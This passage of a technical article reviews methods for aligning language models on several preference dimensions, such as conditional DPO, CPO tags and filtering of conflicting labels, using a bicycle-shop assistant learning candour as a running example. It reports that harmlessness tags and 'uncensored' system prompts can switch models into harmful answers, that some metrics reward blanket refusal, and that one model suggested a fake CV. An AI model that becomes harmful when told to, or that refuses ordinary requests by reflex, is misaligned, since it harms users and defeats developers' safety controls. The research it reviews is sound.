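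Together, the changes raised the average from 40.37 to 45.68 with 14,000 pairs. Separate scoring added 1.78 points, moderate gaps 0.45, higher-scoring winners 1.36, mixed sources 0.65 and low-variance prompts 1.07. He and colleagues got consistent results with another judge and another set of prompts, which makes the general pattern more convincing than any of the smaller differences.

### Labels from private data

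The shop may also have customer ratings that it can't release. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a method for such cases called DPPrefSyn. It converts each private pair into the difference between the two responses' embeddings, groups similar differences and trains a simple reward model on each group. Noise added during this process limits how much any one record can affect the result. A language model then writes several responses to each public prompt. DPPrefSyn picks one of the reward models at random, in proportion to the size of its group, and pairs the response it scores highest with the one it scores lowest. It discards the pair if the gap between the two scores is too small.

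The privacy guarantee depends on a parameter, $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a small extra allowance. At that setting, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the synthetic pairs had a win rate of 56.48 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 37.02 per cent when trained on the real data. Some of that gain may come from a newer model writing better responses than those in the original dataset. The labels also reflect whatever the users liked. They could help the shop with helpfulness, but if customers like confident answers, the labels would favour confidence over candour.

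### Why new pairs need the old labels

B and C each score four points higher than A on candour, so labels based only on candour would treat B over A and C over A alike. But B is less helpful than A, while C is more helpful. Training on enough pairs like B over A could make the assistant candid but unhelpful. The shop should therefore have the judge score every response on helpfulness too, in a separate call so that one score doesn't influence the other.

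A combined score can't replace the two labels because, like UltraFeedback's averages, it would hide which quality decided the preference. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* reports, citing Lin and colleagues (2024), that training on a combined objective tends to favour whichever part is easiest to improve. With separate labels, the shop can find the conflicting pairs and decide how to handle them.

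| Choice | Treatment of B against A | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | B wins because the pair is for candour | More candid, possibly less helpful |
| Weight | Both labels count, in chosen proportions | A weaker preference for one response |
| Drop | The pair leaves the dataset | No lesson from this pair |
| Replace | C against A, and C against B | A preference for an answer with both qualities |

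The effect of weighting follows from the DPO loss. Let $m$ be the model's margin for B over A, and let $w$ be the weight on the candour label. The helpfulness label favours A and gets the remaining weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\log\sigma(m) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = w$. If $w$ is 0.7, the model should learn to prefer B with 70 per cent probability, which is a margin of about 0.85. With equal weights the best margin is 0, where training started, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The updates from the two losses pull in opposite directions and balance at a point that depends on the weights, although *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the losses as exact opposites.

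### Dropping the conflicts

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, propose the strictest rule. A pair is consistent only if the chosen response has a higher reward on every dimension:

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every dimension } j$$

They prove that, in two existing versions of DPO for several dimensions, adding a second dimension opposes the first one's update from a pair if the pair is inconsistent, but not if it is consistent. This doesn't guarantee that a model trained for helpfulness on one set of prompts will stay harmless on others, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

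Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then for helpfulness with different versions of the data. Using only the consistent pairs from UltraFeedback protected harmlessness but eliminated about four-fifths of the helpfulness gain. They suggest that the smaller dataset had lost useful information. They don't report a control using a random subset of the same size, which would have shown how much of the loss came from size alone.

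To handle conflicts between dimensions, Reward Consistency Sampling samples eight new responses to each prompt and adds the two originals. Among the consistent pairs, it keeps the one with the widest helpfulness gap. Each cell in the table gives the harmless rate followed by the helpfulness win rate, both in per cent.

| Data for the helpfulness stage | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 35.9 | 90.4 / 35.9 |
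| Original pairs | 56.5 / 72.3 | 71.2 / 60.2 |
| Only the conflicting original pairs | 43.1 / 74.1 | Not reported |
| Only the consistent original pairs | 91.0 / 43.4 | Not reported |
| Original pairs mixed with harmlessness data | 76.5 / 63.7 | 83.3 / 52.1 |
| New samples, paired by average reward | 74.6 / 66.9 | 80.8 / 55.4 |
| New samples, consistent pairs only | 84.4 / 71.1 | 84.2 / 62.9 |

On UltraFeedback, the new consistent pairs recovered almost all the helpfulness and prevented most of the loss in harmlessness. Some trade-off remained. When Xu and colleagues removed the consistency rule on HelpSteer2 but kept the new samples, harmlessness fell to 70.0 per cent and helpfulness rose to 69.6. The rule therefore raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by almost 7. Their harmlessness measure is the same as MORA's, so a model that refused everything would score well on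 it too.

The method also worked with truthfulness as a third dimension. A model trained on consistent pairs for both helpfulness and truthfulness was 86.3 per cent harmless, compared with 52.7 per cent for one trained on the original pairs. It was also more helpful and equally truthful.

Requiring agreement gets much harder as dimensions are added. Suppose a pair has $K$ labels that are independent and never tie. Whichever response the first label favours, each of the other labels has a one-in-two chance of agreeing, so the share of pairs on which all agree is

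$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K-1} = 2^{1-K}$$

That is half of the pairs for two dimensions, a quarter for three, one in 16 for five and one in 16,384 for 15. Ties reduce the share further, because the rule requires a strict win. If each label ties in a fifth of cases, only 32 per cent of pairs pass with two dimensions.

Real labels aren't independent. Li and colleagues found conflicts in 17.9 per cent of pairs across five dimensions of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, whereas independent labels would conflict in 94 per cent. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.8 per cent of pairs, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if labels were independent. Even when labels are correlated, strict filtering can remove too many pairs if there are many dimensions. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 15 dimensions and had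 fewer than 2,000 pairs left, too few for their comparison. Their labels were probably strongly correlated, since with independent labels they would have needed about 33 million pairs to have 2,000 left.

Sampling more responses helps only while the number of dimensions is small. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If the labels are independent, about 11 of these pairs would be consistent on three dimensions on average, but only 0.003 on 15. Xu and colleagues found a consistent pair for every prompt with two dimensions and for all but 30 prompts with three, the most dimensions they tested. They suggest requiring agreement only on the dimensions that matter for the application. For the shop, those might be candour, helpfulness and safety, but not tone or length.

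### Replacing both responses with a better one

Li and colleagues keep the prompt and look for a third response that beats both originals on every dimension. Their method, SIPO, has five steps:

1. Train a separate model with DPO for each dimension.
2. Combine these models' predictions in different proportions to write several new responses to each conflicting prompt.
3. Have the combined models review each response for faults on every dimension, then revise it.
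4. Use the trained models to estimate rewards, and keep a response only if it beats both originals on each dimension and on several mixtures of the dimensions. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average.
5. Pair the new response with each original as the winner, then continue training.

For the chain question, C would replace the conflict between A and B. C beats A on both qualities. It beats B on helpfulness but ties with it at 5 on candour, so a strict filter would reject that pair. The shop should allow ties at the top of the scale, where no response can do better. For the brake pads, a replacement could say that the assistant can't see them, explain how to measure them and give the thickness at which they need changing, so that the customer has a clear answer once he has measured them.

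On BeaverTails, outside reward models scored SIPO an average of 2.1 higher on helpfulness and 3.0 higher on harmlessness than the methods it was compared with. The filter contributed more than the revision step. But when the outside models scored the new responses directly, they rated them much more harmless than the originals and slightly less helpful (by 0.4) than the more helpful original. Many responses therefore passed a filter they should have failed, which is a risk when the models that write the responses also estimate their rewards. The shop should have a separate judge confirm each replacement.

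SIPO also gave no benefit when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without conflicts, and they tested only two dimensions at a time. For some conflicts, no replacement response can satisfy both dimensions. If a customer demands a one-word answer about which of two handlebar tapes will last longer, no response can follow the instruction and also explain why the answer is uncertain.

### Selecting pairs by how well the dimensions agree

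Strict filtering treats a small conflict on one dimension like a large conflict on several. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, a paper later presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), rank pairs by the amount of disagreement instead. Each pair needs a label on only one dimension. Small reward models, with corrections for a bias towards long responses, estimate the rest. The *preference divergence* of a pair with a label on dimension $k$ is

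$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta r_{k'}$$

where $\Delta r_{k'}$ is the chosen response's estimated lead on another dimension, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the chosen response leads by 0.3 and 0.8 on two other dimensions, the divergence is −1.1. If it trails by 0.3 on the first and leads by 0.1 on the second, the divergence is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the most negative values.

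They also tried keeping every pair and adding the divergence to the DPO margin, which makes conflicting pairs count less. At the start of training, a pair with a divergence of 1 gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair with a divergence of −1 gets 0.73. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on versions of UltraFeedback with two levels of conflict.

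| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Random 30% | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| All pairs, with weights | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| 30% with the most negative divergence | 26.1 | 24.7 |

Selection did best at both levels, and its advantage over using all the data grew as conflicts increased. Selection and training together took 18.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 33.6 for ordinary training and 42.1 for weighting. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence produced a model worse than the starting model.

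This is good evidence for removing bad labels, but Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts mainly as a data-quality problem rather than as real trade-offs between dimensions. That assumption is wrong for a new dimension like candour. In the UltraFeedback-style scores for the brake-pad answers, the cautious answer wins on honesty, ties on truthfulness and loses by two points on both instruction-following and helpfulness. If the pair is labelled for honesty, its unscaled divergence is +4, so it would be among the first removed. The old dimensions would override the new one in exactly the cases the shop wants to change. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, so it might not reveal the damage.

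### Whether dropping conflicts removes the lesson

One objection to dropping conflicting pairs is that a model can't learn to handle a trade-off it never sees. Li and colleagues found some evidence for and against dropping them when they trained models on equally large datasets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of pairs conflicted. More conflict lowered the Pareto front with both training methods they tried. But less conflict generally narrowed the range of behaviour that developers could reach by changing the weights on the two dimensions. Li and colleagues suspect that the data was less varied when it had fewer conflicts, so the models could no longer do as well on one dimension when it had most of the weight.

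None of these experiments tests the objection directly. They all either labelled a conflicting pair by the dimension it was meant to teach or used conflicting labels together. No rule decided when one quality should outweigh the other, so it isn't surprising that these pairs did harm. Conflicting pairs could be much more useful if they were labelled consistently. Bai and colleagues' reward models, for example, learned from mixed data when to put helpfulness or harmlessness first. A fair test would compare dropping conflicting pairs with labelling them by a fixed rule, on new prompts where no response can do well on both dimensions.

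Until someone runs that test, the shop should drop conflicting pairs more readily than conflicting prompts. Suppose 600 pairs pass its candour margin and its human check, and 180 of them conflict with helpfulness. New samples and revisions might produce good replacements for 140 of the 180, which would keep those prompts in the training data without teaching the model to give up candour or helpfulness.

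The mechanics can label the other 40 with a written rule. They choose the more candid answer if a wrong guess could injure someone or damage a bike, and the more helpful answer otherwise. Under this rule, the customer with the tape question gets his one-word guess, but a customer who wants a one-word answer about his brakes doesn't. If the mechanics can't agree on a pair because the right answer depends on how much detail the customer wants, the shop should leave it out of ordinary DPO, since any single label would be wrong for some customers.

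## Training one model to follow different preferences in two stages

A pair with no single right label is still useful if the prompt says what the customer wants. For the question about which of two handlebar tapes will last longer, one response is "Probably the synthetic one." The other gives the same answer and then explains how sweat, rain and grip affect wear. A customer in a hurry would prefer the short response, and a curious one would prefer the explanation. The shop can therefore train on the pair twice, marking the short response as preferred after the instruction "Keep it short" and the long one as preferred after "Explain your reasoning". A preference that depends on a stated instruction or a control tag is called a *conditional preference*.

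In the DPO loss, the instruction becomes part of the prompt, and the model can make progress on these pairs only by learning to follow it. If the model ignores the instruction, the two copies cancel out like opposing labels with equal weights, and the average loss can't fall below its starting value of 0.693. A model that uses the instruction can favor the right response by a margin of 0.85 in both copies, which lowers the loss to 0.356.

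Each response also wins once and loses once, so the pair does not reward longer answers in general. The model can still learn a length shortcut tied to the instruction, for example if the longer response always wins after "Be candid".

### The two stages of CPO

Earlier methods trained models on responses tagged with their scores. In Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO), Guo and colleagues added a preference stage to this training, making two stages in total. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model.

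Stage one is supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. A tag before each prompt names a dimension and a score, such as helpfulness 5, and the response that follows has that score. With $c_1,\dots,c_m$ for the tags, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_m,x)\big]$$

Bad responses are useful at this stage because their tags mark them as bad. In the training text, the shop would put the tag for candour 1 before response A, which tells the customer that the chain will last 5,000 kilometres, and the tag for candour 5 before responses B and C.

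Guo and colleagues used 114,000 examples, about 54,000 of them with tags. The other 60,000 were ordinary conversations, included to preserve the model's ability to hold a longer exchange. The researchers balanced examples with one, two and three tags so that the model would also learn combinations.

The second stage trains the model with DPO on 120,000 preference pairs. UltraFeedback and UltraSafety, which adds harmful prompts, both contain four responses to each prompt. Guo and colleagues attached a request to the prompt, scored the four responses by how well they met it, and formed pairs from those scores. Changing the request can reverse which response in a pair is preferred. The reference model is the model from stage one, and it receives the same tags.

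### How the request changes the ranking

The score that ranks the responses is a weighted sum over the dimensions:

$$R=\sum_i \omega_i g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the prompt requests a score on dimension } i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on dimension $i$, $c_i$ is the requested score, $\omega_i$ is the dimension's weight, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strictly the request applies. A response loses points for scoring above or below the requested score. On a dimension without a request, a higher score is always better.

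In this example, the three answers about the bicycle chain are scored with both dimension weights at 0.5 and the control weight $\lambda$ at 1. A has a helpfulness score of 4 and a candour score of 1, B has 3 and 5, and C has 5 and 5. If the prompt specifies a candour score of 5, A gets $0.5\times4-0.5\times|1-5|=0$ and B gets $0.5\times3-0.5\times|5-5|=1.5$.

| Request | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
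| Candour 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Candour 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |

Response B ranks above response A when the prompt requests candour 5 or makes no request, and A ranks above both other responses when the prompt requests candour 1. Only comparisons within a row matter, because DPO never compares responses to different requests.

The control weight must be large enough for the request to matter. In this example, if $\lambda$ were below 0.25, A would beat B even after a request for candour 5, because A's extra helpfulness would outweigh the penalty. Guo and colleagues used 0.5 for their training data. As they increased the weight, the model's scores first rose and then fell, with the best balance at about 0.4.

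The formula can also penalise a response for exceeding the requested score. If the prompt specifies helpfulness 3 and candour 5, B gets 0 and C gets −1, although C is more helpful and equally candid. A developer who wants the best available answer should request the top score on a dimension or leave it uncontrolled.

### What the second stage added

Guo and colleagues tested each dimension with tags that requested different scores on it, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the result for the lowest requested score, then for the highest.

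| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 4.48 / 6.63 | 8.02 / 8.54 | 5.1 / 6.3 |
| Stage one, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 / 6.83 | 8.30 / 8.78 | 7.5 / 7.2 |
| Both stages of CPO | 1.29 / 6.92 | 5.36 / 8.80 | 1.56 / 7.64 |

Ordinary DPO removed most of the control over helpfulness that the model had learned in stage one. For harmlessness, the tag requesting a harmful answer produced slightly safer answers. Training on pairs ranked by the requested score gave the model a much wider range than stage one alone.

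Nearly all of that extra range is at the low end, so the second stage mostly taught the model to give worse responses when asked. At the highest requested score, CPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.09 points on helpfulness, 0.02 on honesty and about 0.4 on harmlessness.

The settings in between are also uneven, so the tags work better as a rough choice between low and high than as a five-point scale. Requesting helpfulness 4 or 5 gave almost the same result (6.87 and 6.92), and requesting honesty 2 produced more honest answers than requesting honesty 3 (6.86 against 6.32).

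### The headline average

CPO's main result is an average of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, well above the averages of the other methods that Guo and colleagues trained on the same data. This average comes from using the tag helpfulness 5 for the helpfulness test, honesty 5 for the honesty test and harmlessness 5 for the jailbreaks. Using any single tag for all three gives a much lower average.

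| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives in turn | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 throughout | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 throughout | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 throughout | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
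| CPO, best tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

With one fixed tag, CPO at best matches Curry-DPO, and two of its three settings do worse than ordinary DPO. To get the headline result in practice, a developer would have to know in advance which quality each message calls for, information the other methods in the table did not have. This is hardest to know for jailbreaks, which are written to disguise harmful requests.

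A fairer test would request the top score on all three dimensions at once, and the training data included such combinations. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the model is asked about hiding money from law enforcement. With tags for helpfulness 5 and honesty 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When they added harmlessness 5, it warned that hiding money is illegal and suggested legal tax planning. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no benchmark average for the three tags together. It also gives none for CPO without tags, although most customers would use an assistant that way.

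The grading itself seems sound. Human graders gave the headline answers an average of 7.56, close to GPT-4's 7.69.

The low helpfulness score with the harmlessness tag may come from the training data. UltraFeedback has no harmlessness scores, and UltraSafety rates only harmlessness. The model therefore probably saw the harmlessness tag mostly before dangerous requests, where a refusal was often the best answer, and may have learned to treat the tag as a reason to refuse. The shop can avoid this by scoring every response on every dimension and using each tag with all kinds of prompts.

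### Reversed pairs under opposite instructions

A pair can be conditional without any scores. Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, had a model answer a prompt, then criticise its own answer and rewrite it to be harmless. After a system prompt for a harmless assistant, the rewritten answer wins. After one that says "You are an uncensored AI assistant", the original wins. If $y_0$ is the original, $y_1$ the revision, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the matching system prompts, then

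$$p(y_1\succ y_0\mid x,s_1)=p(y_0\succ y_1\mid x,s_0)$$

This doubles the number of training examples without any new responses or labels. Gallego compared the method with DPO on the same pairs, using only the harmless system prompt. The paper doesn't report how many pairs it used. The table shows how often each model followed each system prompt when given harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Followed the harmless prompt (%) | Followed the uncensored prompt (%) |
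|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | None | 73 | 85 |
| OpenHermes 7B | DPO in one direction | 96 | 12 |
| OpenHermes 7B | Reversed pairs | 100 | 100 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None | 88 | 65 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | DPO in one direction | 100 | 0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Reversed pairs | 100 | 96 |

DPO in one direction made the models safe under both instructions. Gallego treats this as a failure because the models lost an ability they had before training. Many developers would consider it a success, since they don't want their assistant to become harmful when someone changes the system prompt. Who is right depends on the dimension. The shop would want instructions to change how much detail its assistant gives, but not to make it guess about brakes.

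The method also worked when Gallego added a second pair of system prompts, one for an honest assistant and one for a role-played character. OpenHermes then followed its instructions 98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 85 per cent before training and 74 per cent after DPO. Both models retained their general ability. OpenHermes's average on four benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 68.6, mostly because it improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its score on the MMLU exam fell by about a point.

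### Rubrics with target scores

Two opposite instructions can't express a moderate amount of a quality. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, uses a rubric and a target score instead:

1. A strong model, the teacher, receives the task, the rubric and a target, such as a low or an extremely high score, and writes a response to match.
2. The teacher summarises the rubric and the target in a short system prompt.
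3. Two responses with different targets form a pair, which enters the dataset twice. Each response wins after the system prompt for its own target.

The experiment used four rubrics describing writing styles, such as absurdist or ornate prose, with three targets each, for a total of 900 samples. The teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, hit the extreme targets fairly well. A separate judge scored their responses an average of 14 and 23 out of 100 when the target was low, and 96 and 98 when it was extremely high.

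Gallego then trained five models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and had them write new pieces under each system prompt. A piece counted as correct if the judge's score fell in the intended band: up to 40 for low, above 40 and up to 92.5 for moderate, and above 92.5 for extremely high.

| Model | Correct band before (%) | Correct band after (%) | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
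|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante 12B | 55 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60 | 83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68 | 77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

These are substantial gains from a small dataset, but the rank correlations show that the models could follow much of the instruction without training. Phi-4 already put the three levels in nearly the right order, so training mainly moved its scores into the right bands. The top band is only 7.5 points wide, which makes a small change in score look like a large gain in accuracy.

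The shop already has a candour rubric, so this method is easy to try. The shop should be cautious about very low targets, because a teacher given the worst score as its target may produce a caricature, as with the opposed prompts in RLCD. Candour is also harder to judge than style, because a reader can see that a review is ornate but can't tell whether the assistant's confidence is justified without knowing what information it has.

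### Weights instead of target scores

All of these methods train on fixed pairs. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, create new pairs throughout training. They also object that CPO needs a score on every dimension for every response, whereas datasets for different dimensions usually contain different prompts and responses. Their method, MO-ODPO, needs only a reward model for each dimension. Each training step works as follows:

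1. Draw random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and write them before the prompt.
2. Have the model in training write two responses.
3. Score both with each reward model, without showing it the weights.
4. Prefer the response with the higher weighted total and make one DPO update.

For the chain question, let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on candour. A gets $4w+(1-w)$ and B gets $3w+5(1-w)$, so A beats B only if $w$ is above 0.8. C beats A at every weight. A user can give candour less weight, but a lower candour score never improves a response's total. Under CPO it can be an advantage, because a request for candour 1 makes A the best of the three.

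In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models on dialogue and summaries, MO-ODPO achieved better combinations of the two rewards than other methods that train a single model. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 responses, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods. A method won only if it was better on one dimension and at least tied on the other.

In one example, a user wants a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks. At the same weight, a model that Gupta and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning suggested a fake CV with invented qualifications.

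The distribution of the random weights strongly affects the model's range of behaviour. On the dialogue data, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that behaved nearly the same at every setting. A developer therefore needs to test the model across the full range of weights before relying on it. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the weights guide the model's output but don't guarantee it.

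### Control with three dimensions

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put weights before the prompt, but train with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), maximises the weighted reward and adds a penalty when the model's average rewards $\bar R$ differ too much from the list of weights $\mathbf p$:

$$\text{penalty}=\max\big(0,\ \text{MSE}(\bar R,\mathbf p)-\phi\big)$$

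MSE is the mean squared error, and $\phi$ is the allowed error, set to 0.1. The balance between reward and penalty changes during training.

Both parts are necessary. He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rewards rise in the same order as the weights and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, tau was 0.96 with the full method, 0.56 without the penalty and 0.02 with the penalty alone. Training with the penalty alone also produced poor rewards.

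One reason may be how the method scales the rewards. A reward equal to the running average becomes 1, and a reward one standard deviation below the average becomes 0.5. With equal weights on two dimensions, the penalty therefore pulls both rewards below average, while the other part of the objective pushes them up. CPO's formula can also penalise a response for exceeding its target, but in CPO the developer chooses the target directly.

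With two dimensions and a Llama 2 model, tau was a perfect 1.00, even for weights the model hadn't seen in training. With three dimensions (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), it fell to 0.661 on average and 0.506 for helpfulness. If no values tie, a tau of 0.506 means about a quarter of pairs are in the wrong order. MOC still did much better than Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method based on supervised tuning, which scored 0.333.

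All these results come from reward models, without human evaluation, and high rewards don't always mean good answers. For example, when a user asked how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping, the model suggested approaching slowly or throwing food when all the weight was on helpfulness, and recommended a really big hat when all the weight was on humour.

### Conflicting pairs as training data

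Conditional training can also use the conflicting pairs that Xu and colleagues would remove. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this on image generators. In its method, MCDPO, the condition specifies whether the chosen image wins, loses or ties on each of five dimensions, including visual appeal and how well the image matches the prompt. Each pair also appears in reverse, with wins and losses swapped. To get the best image, a user requests a win on every dimension.

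In the shop example, the preference for B over A would have the condition "helpfulness: lose, candour: win", and the preference for A over B would have the opposite condition. The model would not learn from either label that a less helpful answer is better in general.

MCDPO keeps CPO's two stages. It first uses supervised training to teach the new parts of the network that read the condition to reproduce winning images, then applies conditional DPO. Skipping the supervised stage sharply reduced performance. The table gives average win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on six automatic measures. Every run had the same limit on training data.

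| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO (%) | MCDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Conflicting only | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Free of conflict | 78.7 | Not reported |

MCDPO learned much more from conflicting pairs than ordinary DPO did. It even produced good images when conditioned on winning in every dimension, a combination that never appears in data made up only of conflicts. This is the best evidence so far that such pairs contain a useful training signal.

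Jang and colleagues go further and describe conflicts as a stronger training signal, but their results don't support this. MCDPO did worse on conflicting pairs than on random ones, and ordinary DPO on conflict-free pairs did slightly better than MCDPO on conflicting ones. Four of the six measures also supplied labels for training. On the other two, MCDPO with random pairs scored 82.9 and 76.7, compared with 79.2 and 76.6 for DPO on conflict-free pairs. Filtering out conflicting pairs is therefore reasonable when enough pairs remain. Whether the same results hold for text is unknown.

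During training, Jang and colleagues randomly changed some wins and losses to ties so that an easy dimension couldn't dominate. This step is worth copying because, without it, the win rate for matching the prompt fell from about 58 to 49 per cent, although the win rate for visual appeal rose from about 92 to 96 per cent.

### Adding another dimension later

A model trained with fixed tags cannot respond sensibly to a tag it has never seen. If the shop first trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, adding candour would mean creating a new tag, scoring the old responses for candour and probably repeating both stages. The number of possible requests also grows quickly with each new dimension. With five scores on each dimension and the option of no request, three dimensions allow 216 combinations and four allow 1,296. With weights in steps of 0.1, the number grows more slowly, from 66 to 286,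 but the fall in MOC's control with a third dimension suggests that adding dimensions is still a problem.

Instructions in ordinary language are more flexible because the shop can describe a new quality to the model, though the model may not follow the description. Gallego tested the safety models with the two instructions that defined the training pairs, and tested the style models with system prompts from the same set of rubrics and targets used in training. Neither experiment shows that training on some qualities helps a model follow instructions about others.

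### Requests for the worse answer

A model trained to follow requests for different levels of harmlessness can also be asked for a low level. At the lowest setting, CPO scored 1.56 for harmlessness, making it more harmful by this measure than the supervised model without preference training, which scored 2.6. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial users could exploit this, and advise developers to consider carefully whether to give full access to the system.

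A company that runs its own assistant can set the tag itself and remove any tags that users type. This won't help if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then choose the tag. It is safer not to train the harmful direction at all. A developer can do this by making the preferred response depend on the instruction only for legitimate choices, and keeping it the same under every instruction for everything else.

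None of the shop's customers need an overconfident answer, so the shop should make length conditional and keep candour fixed. Response D, the 12-word revision of A, is short and fairly candid, so it pairs well with the longer C.

| Pair | Winner after "Keep it short" | Winner after "Explain your reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Handlebar tape: short answer or explanation | Short answer | Explanation |
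| Chain: C or D | D | C |
| Chain: A or D | D | D |
| Brake pads: confident or cautious answer | Cautious answer | Cautious answer |

The tape question and the pair of C and D teach the model to follow the instruction about length. The other two pairs teach it not to guess under either instruction. In stage one, the shop would train on candid answers of both lengths and leave out A, since no instruction should produce it. Both stages should also include some pairs with no instruction, ranked by the answer the shop wants to give by default, because most customers will ask their question without adding an instruction.

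## Adding dimensions in sequence or all at once

Suppose the bicycle shop has 6,000 candour pairs and the 60,000 helpfulness pairs that trained its assistant. It could train on both sets in one run, or on the helpfulness pairs first and then the candour pairs. A shop adding many qualities could introduce them one at a time while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. The order matters because a model can lose an old quality while it learns a new one.

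### How much weight the new pairs get

With mixed data, the model minimises a weighted sum of two average DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

If the shop shuffles the pairs together, $w$ is $6{,}000/66{,}000$, or 9 per cent, so a batch of 64 pairs contains about six candour pairs.

The old pairs also affect candour. In the shop's audit, 15 per cent of them differed clearly in candour, and the less candid response won in 70 per cent of those. At that rate, 6,300 of the old pairs reward overconfidence and 2,700 reward candour. Adding the 6,000 new pairs brings the number favouring candour to 8,700, which is only 58 per cent of the pairs that differ clearly in candour.

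Raising $w$ to 25 per cent makes each new pair count 3.3 times as much as an old one, which lifts that share to 78 per cent. But if the shop does this by repeating new pairs, the model trains on each one 3.3 times in one pass through the old data. At 50 per cent, it trains on each one ten times and may start to memorise them. Using only 18,000 of the old pairs also gives a weight of 25 per cent, without repetition. Relabelling or replacing the 6,300 harmful pairs first is better still, because no choice of weight makes them useful for candour.

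A developer needs to run the same check on public datasets before mixing them in. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify responses from two of these datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 per cent of the chosen responses were unsafe, because a chosen response only has to be the safer of the two. In the part of HH-RLHF they used, 87.2 per cent of the rejected responses were safe. Adding more data like this wouldn't reliably teach a model to be safe.

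### When the losses pull against each other

Even with clean labels, training on a weighted sum of losses can improve one dimension while worsening another. Each loss has a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If the gradients for helpfulness and candour conflict, a step against their weighted sum can lower the helpfulness loss while raising the candour loss.

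Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, correct each step to reduce this damage. Their method, RACO, computes a separate DPO gradient $g_i$ for each dimension and combines them with the developer's weights $w_i$ into the ordinary step $g_0$. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find correction weights $p_i$, which favour the dimensions that the ordinary step serves worst. The final step is

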